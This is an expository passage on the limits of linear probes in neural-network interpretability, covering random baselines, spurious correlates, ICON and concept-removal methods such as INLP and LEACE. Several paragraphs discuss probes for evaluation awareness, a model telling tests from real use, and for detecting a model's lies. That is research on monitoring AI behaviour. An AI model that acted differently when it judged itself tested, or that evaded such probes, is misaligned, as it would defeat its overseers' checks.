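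The first test used linear probes to predict whether a film review was positive or negative from activations averaged over the text. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT were much more accurate than random guessing, the usual comparison. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers were starting to do better. In the second test, on part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a majority baseline. The third test measured how well a linear probe on Pythia-160m, a small language model, could predict the coordinates of places from their names. The final layers were clearly better than the random baseline, so the check doesn't reject every result.

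Probes do well on random networks because these networks scramble information without destroying it. The numbers for "wonderful" are random, but they are the same each time the word occurs and differ from the numbers for "dreadful", so a probe can learn from labelled reviews which numbers go with praise.

But if a probe does no better on a trained network than on a random one, that is only weak evidence that the trained network doesn't use the concept. Both networks may carry the same information in an equally accessible form, while only the trained one has later layers that use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly warns against concluding from its results that the layers that fail this test contain no information about part of speech. They do contain it, and much of it is already available in the list of numbers the model looks up for each word. The random baseline tests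 whether training made the concept easier to decode, but it doesn't test the link from activation to output.

Hewitt and Liang's table shows how much the choice of baseline matters. ELMo's second layer scores only 0.3 points higher than an untrained network on accuracy but nearly 11 points higher on selectivity, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about part of speech.

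### Training a network that has no need for tense

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether information that can be decoded from a network is necessarily useful to it by choosing the network's training data. Their networks took pairs of sentences from the MultiNLI dataset, a premise and a hypothesis, and classified whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. Each network turned each sentence into a single vector, and a final classifier compared the two vectors.

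They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help to tell one answer from another. They did the same for subject number, keeping only singular subjects, and for object number. For comparison, they trained other networks on random samples of the same size from the full data, in which these properties varied. They then trained probes on the sentence vectors, using the balanced probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues, which prevent a probe from succeeding by memorising particular words.

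One of their networks, an averaged BiLSTM, reads a sentence in both directions and averages its activations over the words. The probes had the following accuracy on this network.

| Property | Property varied in training (%) | Property never varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across all four types of network and all three properties, the largest drop in probe accuracy was 2.6 points, and in a few cases the probe did slightly better when the property had never varied. The networks trained only on past-tense pairs were also slightly better at judging such pairs (65.08% against 63.53% for the averaged BiLSTM), so training without variation in tense did not hurt their performance on those pairs.

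Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. Each embedding is a list of numbers for a word, which an earlier system had learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaged BiLSTM on the full data with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. About two-thirds of its margin over chance had therefore depended on the pretrained embeddings. A researcher who probed only the finished network might have mistakenly concluded that it learned this information during training on inference.

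The remaining third did not depend on tense being useful either. With random embeddings, probes predicted tense with 63.75% accuracy when tense had varied in the training data and 63.07% when it hadn't.

Their last experiment replaced English with strings of letters. The premise implied the hypothesis if both began with the same letter, a or b. The experimenters inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the right answer, and a network trained on the task reached 100% accuracy. A probe could still predict from the network's activations whether a string contained a c, with 90.3% accuracy against a majority baseline of 50.2%. When they trained the network to hide this information from a classifier, a new probe still recovered it with at least 94% accuracy in every setting they tried.

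These results are strong evidence against inferring that a property helped with the training task because a probe can find it. They are weaker evidence about use, because a network can depend on a property that it didn't need in training. Suppose a network's score for "implied" includes 3 times a tense entry, and that entry is +1 for every past-tense sentence. If all the training sentences are in the past tense, this term always adds 3, just as a constant would, and training has no particular reason to remove it. If a researcher now sets the entry to −1, the score drops by 6. By the definition of use adopted here, the network uses tense for that score, even though tense never helped it to choose between answers. Ravichander and colleagues did not intervene on the activations of their sentence encoders, so their comparison can't rule this out. (Their filter was also imperfect. Its tense labels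 agreed with those of the standard probing dataset for about 89% of sentences.)

The experiment with the letter c comes closer to showing that a decodable property was not used. It was effectively a randomised experiment on the input, because c did vary, at random and independently of the first letter. The network gave the right answer whether or not c was present, though c may have slightly changed the network's scores.

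### How much a high accuracy should change our minds

High accuracy is evidence of use only to the extent that it is more common for concepts a network uses than for concepts it doesn't. The *likelihood ratio* expresses this as

P(high accuracy | used) / P(high accuracy | not used)

and multiplying the prior odds of use by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that probes reach high accuracy for 95% of used concepts and 80% of unused ones. The ratio is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Imagine 1,000 concepts, half of them used. Probes succeed on 475 of the used concepts and 400 of the unused ones, so 475 of the 875 successes, or 54%, are concepts the network uses. A successful probe has moved us from 50% to 54%. If we had started at 10%, it would have moved us to about 12%. Someone who is confident after seeing such a result that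 the network uses tense must have been fairly confident already.

With the same numbers, a probe's failure is more informative than its success. Probes fail on 25 used concepts and 100 unused ones, so a failure lowers the probability that the model uses the concept from 50% to 20%. Ravichander and colleagues likewise remark that a negative result can mean more than a positive one.

A stricter test helps only if unused concepts fail it more often than used ones do. If a better baseline cut the success rate for unused concepts from 80% to 40% and left the rate for used concepts at 95%, a success would raise the probability of use from 50% to 70%. But if it halved both rates, the likelihood ratio for a success would still be 1.19, so a success would be no stronger evidence than before. A failure would be much weaker evidence, lowering the probability only to about 47%. Control tasks screen out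 probes that memorise, and comparisons with random networks screen out concepts that any network would carry. How much these checks raise the likelihood ratio depends on how often the concepts that fail them are unused, which the probe doesn't measure.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined how often decodable concepts affect a model's answers. They gave three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters two-digit numbers to add and multiply, and tested for 108 concepts, such as the digits of each number and the carry, at five layers of each model. The concept was decodable in 89% of these 1,620 cases. Where a concept's activations also formed a recognisable shape, the researchers replaced the part of the activation along that shape's directions with its average. They then measured the change in the model's score for the correct answer, compared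 with the same treatment of random directions. For the most central concepts, the change was at least 0.5 in 154 of 337 cases (46%) and at least 1.0 in only 20%. Other things being equal, a fall of 0.5 cuts the odds of the correct answer by about 40%.

All 337 cases had passed the test for decodability, so the 46% is a rough real counterpart to the invented 54%. It may be too low, because Kumar and colleagues measured effects only on the answer and counted only the effects of changing the directions that formed the shape. When they averaged out everything the probe had found, the score for the correct answer fell by an average of 0.85 more than it did with random directions. For the shape's directions alone, the average difference was 0.55. The 46% also depends on how large an effect must be to count, as the drop to 20% shows.

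Other models also show a gap between a probe's accuracy and its direction's effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between categories were linearly decodable in all four models it tested. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the probes often had reasonable accuracy, but changing the activations along the probes' directions had little effect on which words the model predicted. Accuracy can also fail to show where in a network a concept matters. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, was 100% accurate at all 32 layers. The paper's intervention had its largest effect at layer 5, a difference between layers that the accuracy scores did not show.

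### When a probe fails

A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the activation lacks information about the concept. Suppose an activation has two entries, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the concept is whether the two entries match. A straight line can't separate (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. The fitting method described earlier does worse, ending with every weight at zero and giving each label a probability of 50%.

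The network's next layer can extract this concept with only two units. Let r(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, a common non-linear step in neural networks. Then

r(h₁ + h₂) + r(−h₁ − h₂)

equals 2 if the entries match and 0 if they don't. A network could base its output entirely on this sum while a linear probe on the layer below found nothing. The string task of Ravichander and colleagues has the same form, since the network has to judge whether two first letters match, and their networks learned it perfectly. As Pimentel and colleagues note, critics of simple probes have long pointed out that most networks aren't trained to make information linearly separable, so there is no strong reason to expect it.

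A probe can also fail because it had too few training examples, because the researcher looked at the wrong layer or token position, or because the labels divide sentences differently from the way the network does. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call it inappropriate to conclude from low accuracy that a property is absent, or from high accuracy that the model uses it. The fall from 50% to 20% in the illustration assumes that probes fail on only 5% of the concepts a network uses. If networks often use concepts in a non-linear form, that figure is too low for linear probes. If it were 15%, a failure would lower the probability of use only to about 43%.

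Trying a non-linear probe as well can help show whether a linear probe did badly because it was too simple. In *Refit the Probe*, the non-linear probe recovered nothing extra in the networks where the linear probe had done badly, which makes that explanation less likely. When a non-linear probe succeeds, the result can be hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each other word depends on. A simple probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. The difference might mean that ELMo encoded some grammatical structure in a form that only the more flexible probe could detect, but that probe also scored 93.0% on the matching control task, where the answers were random.

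## Concepts that are correlated with other features

A probe can pass every check in the last section and still predict the concept from a correlated feature. If most past-tense sentences in a dataset contain a date and most present-tense ones don't, a probe trained to detect past tense may have learned to detect dates. The activations might then carry no information about tense beyond what the dates provide.

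### Three networks

Let C be the concept, equal to +1 for a past-tense sentence and −1 for a present-tense one. Let D be another feature, equal to +1 if the sentence contains a date and −1 if it doesn't. Each value of C and D occurs in half of the sentences, and C and D agree in 90% of them, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Out of 1,000 sentences, 450 are in the past tense with a date and 450 are in the present tense without one. Of the other 100, 50 are in the past tense without a date and 50 are in the present tense with one.

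Suppose three networks process these sentences. Network 1 stores only D in its activations and outputs D. Network 2 stores both C and D and outputs D. Network 3 also stores both but outputs C, so it is the only one that uses the concept.

The best probe for C on network 1 guesses that C equals D, which is right 90% of the time. The best probe on each of the other two networks is right 100% of the time. The majority baseline is 50%, so C counts as decodable from all three. A control task with random labels would not single out network 1, because its probe has learned a real regularity in the data rather than memorised labels. A more useful baseline is the accuracy of predicting C from D alone, which is 90%, and the probe on network 1 doesn't beat it.

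Suppose the researcher now tests the same probes on *decorrelated* data, in which C and D are independent. Accuracy falls to 50% on network 1 but stays at 100% on the other two. This shows that network 1 doesn't store C. Networks 2 and 3 have identical activations, like the pair in the last section, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

Suppose the researcher replaces a sentence's whole activation with one from a donor sentence that has the opposite C. The output always flips in network 3, but it also flips in 82% of cases in network 2, which ignores C, because the donor usually has the opposite D as well. D agrees with C in 90% of sentences. The two sentences have different values of D when D agrees with C in both sentences or in neither, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

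The researcher can avoid this by choosing *matched* donors, which have the same D as the recipient but the opposite C. The output then never flips in networks 1 and 2 and always flips in network 3.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | D | C and D | C and D |
| Outputs | D | D | C |
| Probe accuracy for C, original data | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe accuracy for C, decorrelated data | 50% | 100% | 100% |
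| Output flips, donors otherwise random | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| Output flips, donors share D | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An intervention has the same confound unless the inputs vary C independently of the features correlated with it. The 82% is a real causal effect, but it is the effect of replacing everything that differs between the two sentences, not just C.

Decorrelated data don't fully solve the problem for interventions. If C and D are independent, a donor with the opposite C still has a different D half the time, so the output of network 2 flips in 50% of cases. To conclude that C makes no difference, the researcher would also have to try donors with the same C and find that they flip the output equally often. On the original data, even this comparison is misleading, because donors with the same C flip the output in only 18% of cases.

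### Why a perfect probe can still rely on D

On network 2, a probe could predict C perfectly without D. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, examined whether training would produce such a probe under favourable conditions. The activation z has one part, z_p, that changes when the concept changes, and a separate part, z_m, that holds the features for the network's main task. A linear probe on z_p alone can classify every training example correctly. The activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no bias. Training picks the probe with the largest *margin*, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example.

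Their Lemma 3.1 needs one more assumption. Take the best probe that uses only z_p, and call the examples nearest to its boundary the margin points. The assumption is that some linear rule on z_m gives the correct concept label for all the margin points. It can be wrong about every other example. Under these conditions, the lemma states, the trained probe has the form

w_p·z_p + w_m·z_m, with w_m ≠ 0

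so it puts weight on the main-task features even though they cannot improve its accuracy.

The proof starts from the clean probe w_p·z_p, scaled so that its score is +1 or −1 at the margin points, and tilts it slightly towards z_m:

α(w_p·z_p) + ‖w_p‖√(1 − α²)(ε·z_m)

Here ‖w_p‖ is the length of w_p, ε is a unit vector along which z_m classifies the margin points correctly, and α is slightly less than 1. The tilted weight vector is as long as the original, so the margin grows if every example's score times its label is now above 1. At a margin point, the first term falls from 1 to α, but the second term adds a positive amount. This gain is always larger than the loss if the tilt is small enough. With α = 0.995, for example, the loss is only 0.005, while the factor √(1 − α²) in the gain is about 0.1. All the other examples started above 1 and stay there if the tilt is small enough, so the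 clean probe never has the largest margin.

For example, suppose network 2 instead stores C three times as strongly in mismatched sentences, as +3 or −3. A probe that reads only the C entry is always right and has a margin of 1. Its margin points are the sentences in which C and D agree. A probe with equal weights on the two entries is also always right, and its margin is √2, or about 1.41, which is the largest possible. But if this second probe is given a mismatched sentence in which C has the usual strength of 1, the two entries cancel and the score is 0. The probe then can't classify the sentence, although the C entry alone would be enough to do so. Testing the probe on data like the training set would not reveal this failure, because its accuracy there is perfect.

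The lemma doesn't apply to the original network 2, where every sentence is equally close to the clean probe's boundary. All the sentences are therefore margin points, and D is wrong about 100 of them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that when the concept occupies a single entry, the condition on margin points is necessary as well as sufficient, so the probe with the largest margin would ignore D. In real activations, whose entries vary continuously, usually only a few examples lie exactly at the margin, so the condition is much easier to meet.

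Researchers also rarely train a probe until it reaches the largest margin. If the data are separable, the usual method of raising the probability of the correct labels approaches that margin only with unlimited training. If we train a probe on the original network 2 starting from zero weights, the first update changes the weights on C and D in the ratio 1 to 0.8. Further training gradually corrects this ratio, but if training stops early, the probe still relies partly on D.

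Kumar, Tan and Sharma mainly studied methods that use a probe to delete a concept, which may delete part of D as well, but they also produced a real counterpart to network 1. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "never" and "nothing". They then trained probes to predict negation from its activations, on datasets that varied in how often negation and contradiction agreed. When the two agreed 50% of the time, and so were uncorrelated, the probes' accuracy was about 50%. Accuracy rose with agreement, although the network had not changed. Anyone who probed only the correlated data would have concluded that the network encoded negation.

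Probes with the same accuracy can differ in how much they rely on the wrong feature. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compared probes for several concepts, including the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Some tests edited the input, aiming to change only an irrelevant feature, such as whether the review uses the first person. In ordinary reviews, first-person framing is unrelated to sentiment, whereas negation tends to occur in negative reviews. Yet the probes relied on first-person framing at least as much as on negation. The effect depended on which features were correlated in the probe's training data, and training on decorrelated data removed the systematic part of it. So a probe can rely on a feature that is unrelated to the concept in the language as a whole, if the two are correlated in its training data.

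### Probes that learned the format of the prompt

Researchers often create these correlations by taking a probe's positive examples from one source and its negatives from another. This has often happened in research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A typical probe learns to separate benchmark questions from messages that people sent to a chatbot. The two groups differ in context, but benchmark questions also have a recognisable format, such as four lettered options.

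Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format by using prompts from all four combinations of context (test or real use) and format (benchmark or casual). The casual test prompts were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. Another language model created the user requests in benchmark format by rewriting real chatbot messages as multiple-choice or structured word problems. The probes used activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

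| Probe's training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | User request, casual format | User request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe separates the two groups it was trained on almost perfectly, but it is almost always wrong on the mismatched groups, just as the probe on network 1 would be. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and casual requests, so a difference in length doesn't explain the result. When the requests were rewritten in an academic tone, without a benchmark template, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so it had evidently learned to detect the template.

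The second probe no longer follows the format. Devbunova concludes that it has learned the underlying concept, but the design doesn't quite support this, because decorrelating the context from format leaves its correlations with other features in place. All the user requests, in both formats, came from a single collection of chatbot conversations, and none of the test prompts did, so a probe could separate them by subject matter or phrasing. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little to indicate that the model is being tested, and Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are only proxies.

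In some datasets the correlation is perfect. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they labelled as deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation for what one has observed). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a linear probe predicted the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark, with all the deductive questions coming from LogiQA, so the probe could have achieved this by identifying the benchmark.

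Sahoo and colleagues then used linear regression to remove everything in the activations that could be predicted from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%. They concluded that format explained all of the original result. This is too strong, because each label corresponded to exactly one benchmark. Removing what the benchmark predicts therefore removes the average differences between the three groups of activations, whatever caused them, so accuracy would have fallen to near chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove genuine signal. Their study does show that the original 100% accuracy is no evidence that the model represents types of reasoning, because recognising the benchmark would be enough to produce it.

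A probe that tracks the wrong feature can score worse than chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes that should rank answers the model believes above answers that contradict its beliefs. The test data separated truth from compliance with instructions. Nearly all the earlier probes did worse than random guessing, which suggests that they had learned to detect compliance. A new probe, trained on data that included examples that conflicted with the model's instructions, ranked the answers perfectly.

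### Decorrelated and matched test data

The simplest way to decorrelate C and D is to discard data. From the original 1,000 sentences, a researcher can keep all 100 mismatched ones and 50 of each matched kind, which leaves 200 sentences with each combination equally common. Matched pairs, which share D but differ in C, are also limited by the number of mismatched sentences. Each pair includes one, so the dataset provides only 100 pairs if no sentence appears twice.

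A quick check is to report the accuracy on mismatched examples separately. For network 1 it is 0%, which the overall 90% conceals. Kumar, Tan and Sharma turn this into a *spuriousness score*,

|1 − A/A*|

where A is the probe's accuracy on the mismatched examples and A* is the accuracy on the same examples of a probe trained with D held constant. On network 1, a probe trained only on sentences with dates can learn nothing about C and is right about half the mismatched sentences, so the score is |1 − 0/0.5| = 1. On network 2 both accuracies are 100%, so the score is 0.

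Sometimes the data lack the examples needed to separate a concept from a correlated feature. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, had this problem with a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Linear probes ranked employment status as the most important concept after age itself. The researchers couldn't check this with a test set in which employment status was unrelated to age, because their youngest age groups included no retired people. They could build such a test set for sex, which the probes ranked next. The network's average error, about 2.9 years, was practically the same whether or not sex was correlated with age in the test set, so the network was probably not using sex as a stand-in for age.

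Researchers can also write the missing combinations, as Devbunova did, but rewriting may introduce new differences. Some of the rewritten requests contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in. Before Devbunova removed these, the standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. Afterwards it classified 94–95% as tests, so the filled-in answers had hidden part of the effect. Klein had two language models check that each edit changed only the intended feature, and compared the results with those of placebo edits.

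All these methods require the researcher to know what D is and to have labels for it. A probe for tense could pass every test designed around dates and still be detecting some other feature that nobody had thought of.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Audits often involve dozens of correlated concepts, and few datasets are large enough to balance all of them at once. Rane and colleagues propose a statistical alternative called ICON (Independent Canonical concepts). It predicts a layer's activations from the concepts, the reverse of what a probe does, and measures how much of the variance in those activations each concept explains, given all the others. The researcher also includes the outcome, the label the network was trained to predict.

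First, ICON uses *partial least squares*, a technique for finding what two large sets of variables have in common. It finds the weighted sum of the concepts and the weighted sum of the activation's entries that have the largest covariance. It then subtracts what these sums account for and looks for another pair in what is left, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

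In the second step, for each pair, ICON regresses the weighted sum of activation entries on the concepts, adding the concepts one at a time from the largest squared weight to the smallest. Each concept gets credit only for the extra variance it explains when added, so any variance two concepts share goes to the one with the larger weight. The concepts' shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 100%.

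The output of network 2 is D, but a probe can predict C from it with 90% accuracy. If a researcher gives ICON both C and D, their weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 1, so D enters first and explains all the variance, leaving none for C to explain. Including both concepts is the usual remedy for omitted-variable bias, applied here to activations.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they knew what had caused each visual feature. They trained 90 small networks and examined 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the images and therefore none on the activations. Some of these irrelevant concepts were correlated with concepts that did influence the images. As this correlation increased from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concepts' scores rose by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON.

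Their next test used photographs of skin lesions. They trained a classifier to recognise melanoma and other conditions, using only photographs that didn't show the edge of a microscope lens. They then pasted an artificial lens into some of the melanoma photographs in the test set. Depending on how many they altered, the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. They scored 18 variables (nine artifacts, such as rulers and plasters, and nine diagnostic classes) and rescaled each method's scores to add up to 100%. In the last two layers, the lens's share reached 12% with the linear probe, about twice what it would be if all 18 variables scored equally, but stayed below 1% with ICON.

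They assumed that the true importance of the lens in these layers was zero, since a classifier that had never seen it couldn't have learned to rely on it. That is reasonable, but a network can react to an unfamiliar object. Comparing the classifier's output on the same photograph with and without the lens would test the assumption directly.

ICON also depends on the list of concepts and the quality of their labels. Suppose the researcher examining the output of network 2 has never thought of D, and nothing else on the list stands in for it. ICON then gives C a share of 64%, the square of its correlation with the output, and reports the other 36% as unexplained. A large unexplained share can be a sign that a concept is missing, but it can also mean that the network stores a listed concept in a non-linear form. Mislabelled data can cause a similar error. If the labels for D are wrong in 15%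 of sentences, their correlation with the output is only 0.7, so C enters first and gets 64%, and D gets about 9%.

Even with a complete list and perfect labels, ICON only divides up a layer's variance and doesn't measure effects on the output. Networks 2 and 3 have the same activations, so with the same list of variables ICON gives them the same shares at that layer, although only network 3 uses C. A concept with a tiny share can also determine everything the network does. For example, if 99 of a layer's 100 entries store one feature and the last stores an unrelated concept, that concept accounts for 1% of the variance, but the next layer might use only that entry.

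The simulation can't address this limitation, because its measure of true importance was also a share of the layer's variance. Rane and colleagues recommend tracking a concept's share through the layers to the output, since a network tends to discard information that isn't needed for its prediction. In the skin-cancer classifiers, the lens had a visible share in the early layers whether or not it had appeared in the training data, but it kept a large share up to the output only in a network that had learned to rely on it. Even at the output, ICON shows only an association between the listed concepts and the prediction. Rane and colleagues describe the method as observational and advise researchers to validate its results with targeted tests.

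A network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON attributed the variance in its output mainly to sex, which had a correlation of about 0.23 with binge drinking in the data. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy was only 53.3%. This suggests that most of the original network's accuracy above chance depended on sex, although the researchers tested this by training a second network, not by changing the information about sex inside the first.

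## Removing a concept from the activations

A researcher can remove a concept from a model's activations without training another model. If the model uses tense to choose between "swam" and "swims", it should choose less accurately once tense is removed. However, it is hard to remove all the information about tense without changing anything else.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a procedure that starts from an ordinary linear probe with weight vector w. To remove the information this probe relies on, they subtract the part of each activation h that lies along w:

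h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

For h = (2, 1) and w = (1, −3), w·h is −1 and w·w is 10, so h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)w = (2, 1) + 0.1 × (1, −3) = (2.1, 0.7). Then w·h′ = 2.1 − 2.1 = 0. The subtraction makes w·h′ zero for every activation, so the probe gives every sentence the same score. The vectors v for which w·v = 0 form the *null space* of w, and the subtraction projects h onto it.

A new probe trained on the altered activations may still predict the concept from another direction. *Iterative null-space projection* (INLP), the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used, therefore repeats the training and projection until a new probe scores within one percentage point of the majority baseline. The researcher then passes the altered activations through the rest of the network and measures how much worse the network does its task.

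Deleting almost anything from a network can hurt its performance, so the procedure has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this hurts performance as much as removing the concept does, the drop is no evidence that the concept matters. The second restores the deleted information by attaching to each altered activation a short vector that represents the correct label, then retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage.

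Elazar and colleagues tested six properties in BERT by altering the activations of its last layer, just before the model chooses a word. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any alteration was 94.12% for the first three properties below and 94.00% for the other three, which came from a different dataset. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

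| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
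| Named entity | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85.12% accuracy, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. Probes were about as good at finding phrase boundaries as at finding some of the properties that mattered for word prediction. Ravichander and colleagues had led people to expect this mismatch between decodability and use.

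The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the size of the drop is about −0.09, so a property's probe accuracy did not predict its importance. But with only six properties, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The drops are also hard to compare because they have exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, which ranges from 738 for dependencies down to 22 for phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these differences in the number of directions prevent them from ranking the properties by importance.

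The finding about phrase boundaries is also specific to one layer and one task. With the target word hidden, BERT predicted it with 57.71% accuracy before anything was removed. Removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries to predict a hidden word but make little use of them by the last layer, especially when the word is visible.

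Removing part of speech from the activations affected some kinds of words much more than others. BERT's accuracy at predicting a hidden word fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some of the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Merely scrambling the activations would be less likely to produce such a specific kind of mistake.

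### Deleting fewer directions

BERT's activations have 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little. Two later methods delete far fewer. *Mean projection*, which needs no trained probe, computes the average activation of the examples with each label, subtracts the average of all other examples, and removes the resulting direction. For 12 part-of-speech tags, it removes 12 directions instead of 264.

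*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that removing all linear information about a concept means making the average activation the same for every label. The losses commonly used to train probes are convex, so the average loss over activations with the same label is never lower than the loss at their average activation. If past-tense and present-tense sentences have the same average activation, a linear probe therefore can't achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activation. If the averages differ, some linear probe can do better. For a concept with k labels, making the averages equal requires removing at most k − 1 directions.

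There are many ways to make the averages equal, and the method called LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared change. If μ is the average activation, it computes

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here W rescales the activations so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a step called whitening. P selects the directions that covary with the labels after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the part of the activation that P selects.

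In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties, using all three methods. Word prediction accuracy before any removal was again 94.12%.

| Directions removed | Dependency (%) | Part of speech, 45 tags (%) | Part of speech, 12 tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
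| Random, as many as INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so by the procedure's own rule there was no evidence that BERT used those two. But removing the same number of random directions can delete more of the activations. INLP needed 779 directions for dependencies this time, and removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing. The directions INLP finds overlap much more. In the version with hidden words, removing 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. When a method removes this many directions, the comparison with random ones is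 therefore weak evidence either way.

Mean projection and LEACE easily pass the same control for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the correct labels, accuracy rose to 96.6–96.8% with either method, but only to 87.06% for dependencies with INLP. The fair target is about 97–98% rather than 94%, because Elazar and colleagues found that the labels raise accuracy by three or four points even when the activations are intact. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' figures come from a single run, but they report similar results in other runs.

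The original claim that BERT uses grammatical information to predict words still holds, but most of the original loss was a side effect of INLP. Removing dependencies causes a loss of 87 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The 45 part-of-speech tags now matter more than dependencies, which reverses the original order. Phrase boundaries, where the original results contrast most sharply with probe accuracy, remain untested with the newer methods because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't obtain the data. They expect no effect there, which is plausible, since even INLP had none in the setting with visible words.

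The removal method can also change which layer appears to matter most for a concept. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. The largest effect was at layer 6 with INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which deleted 17.

### Damage to correlated features

A small deletion can still delete the wrong thing. Kumar, Tan and Sharma's Lemma 3.1, described in the last section, gives conditions under which the best-fitting probe puts weight on features correlated with the concept. Their Theorem 3.2 follows this probe into INLP. If the probe's weights are w_p on the concept's own features and w_m on the others, with w_m ≠ 0, Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that

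- if w_p ≠ 0, the first projection mixes the two kinds of feature, and no later projection can separate them again;
- if w_p = 0, the first projection damages the other features and leaves the concept untouched;
- each further projection shortens the activations, provided that the new probe has found a direction the earlier ones missed and the activations still vary along it, so enough projections can reduce them to zero.

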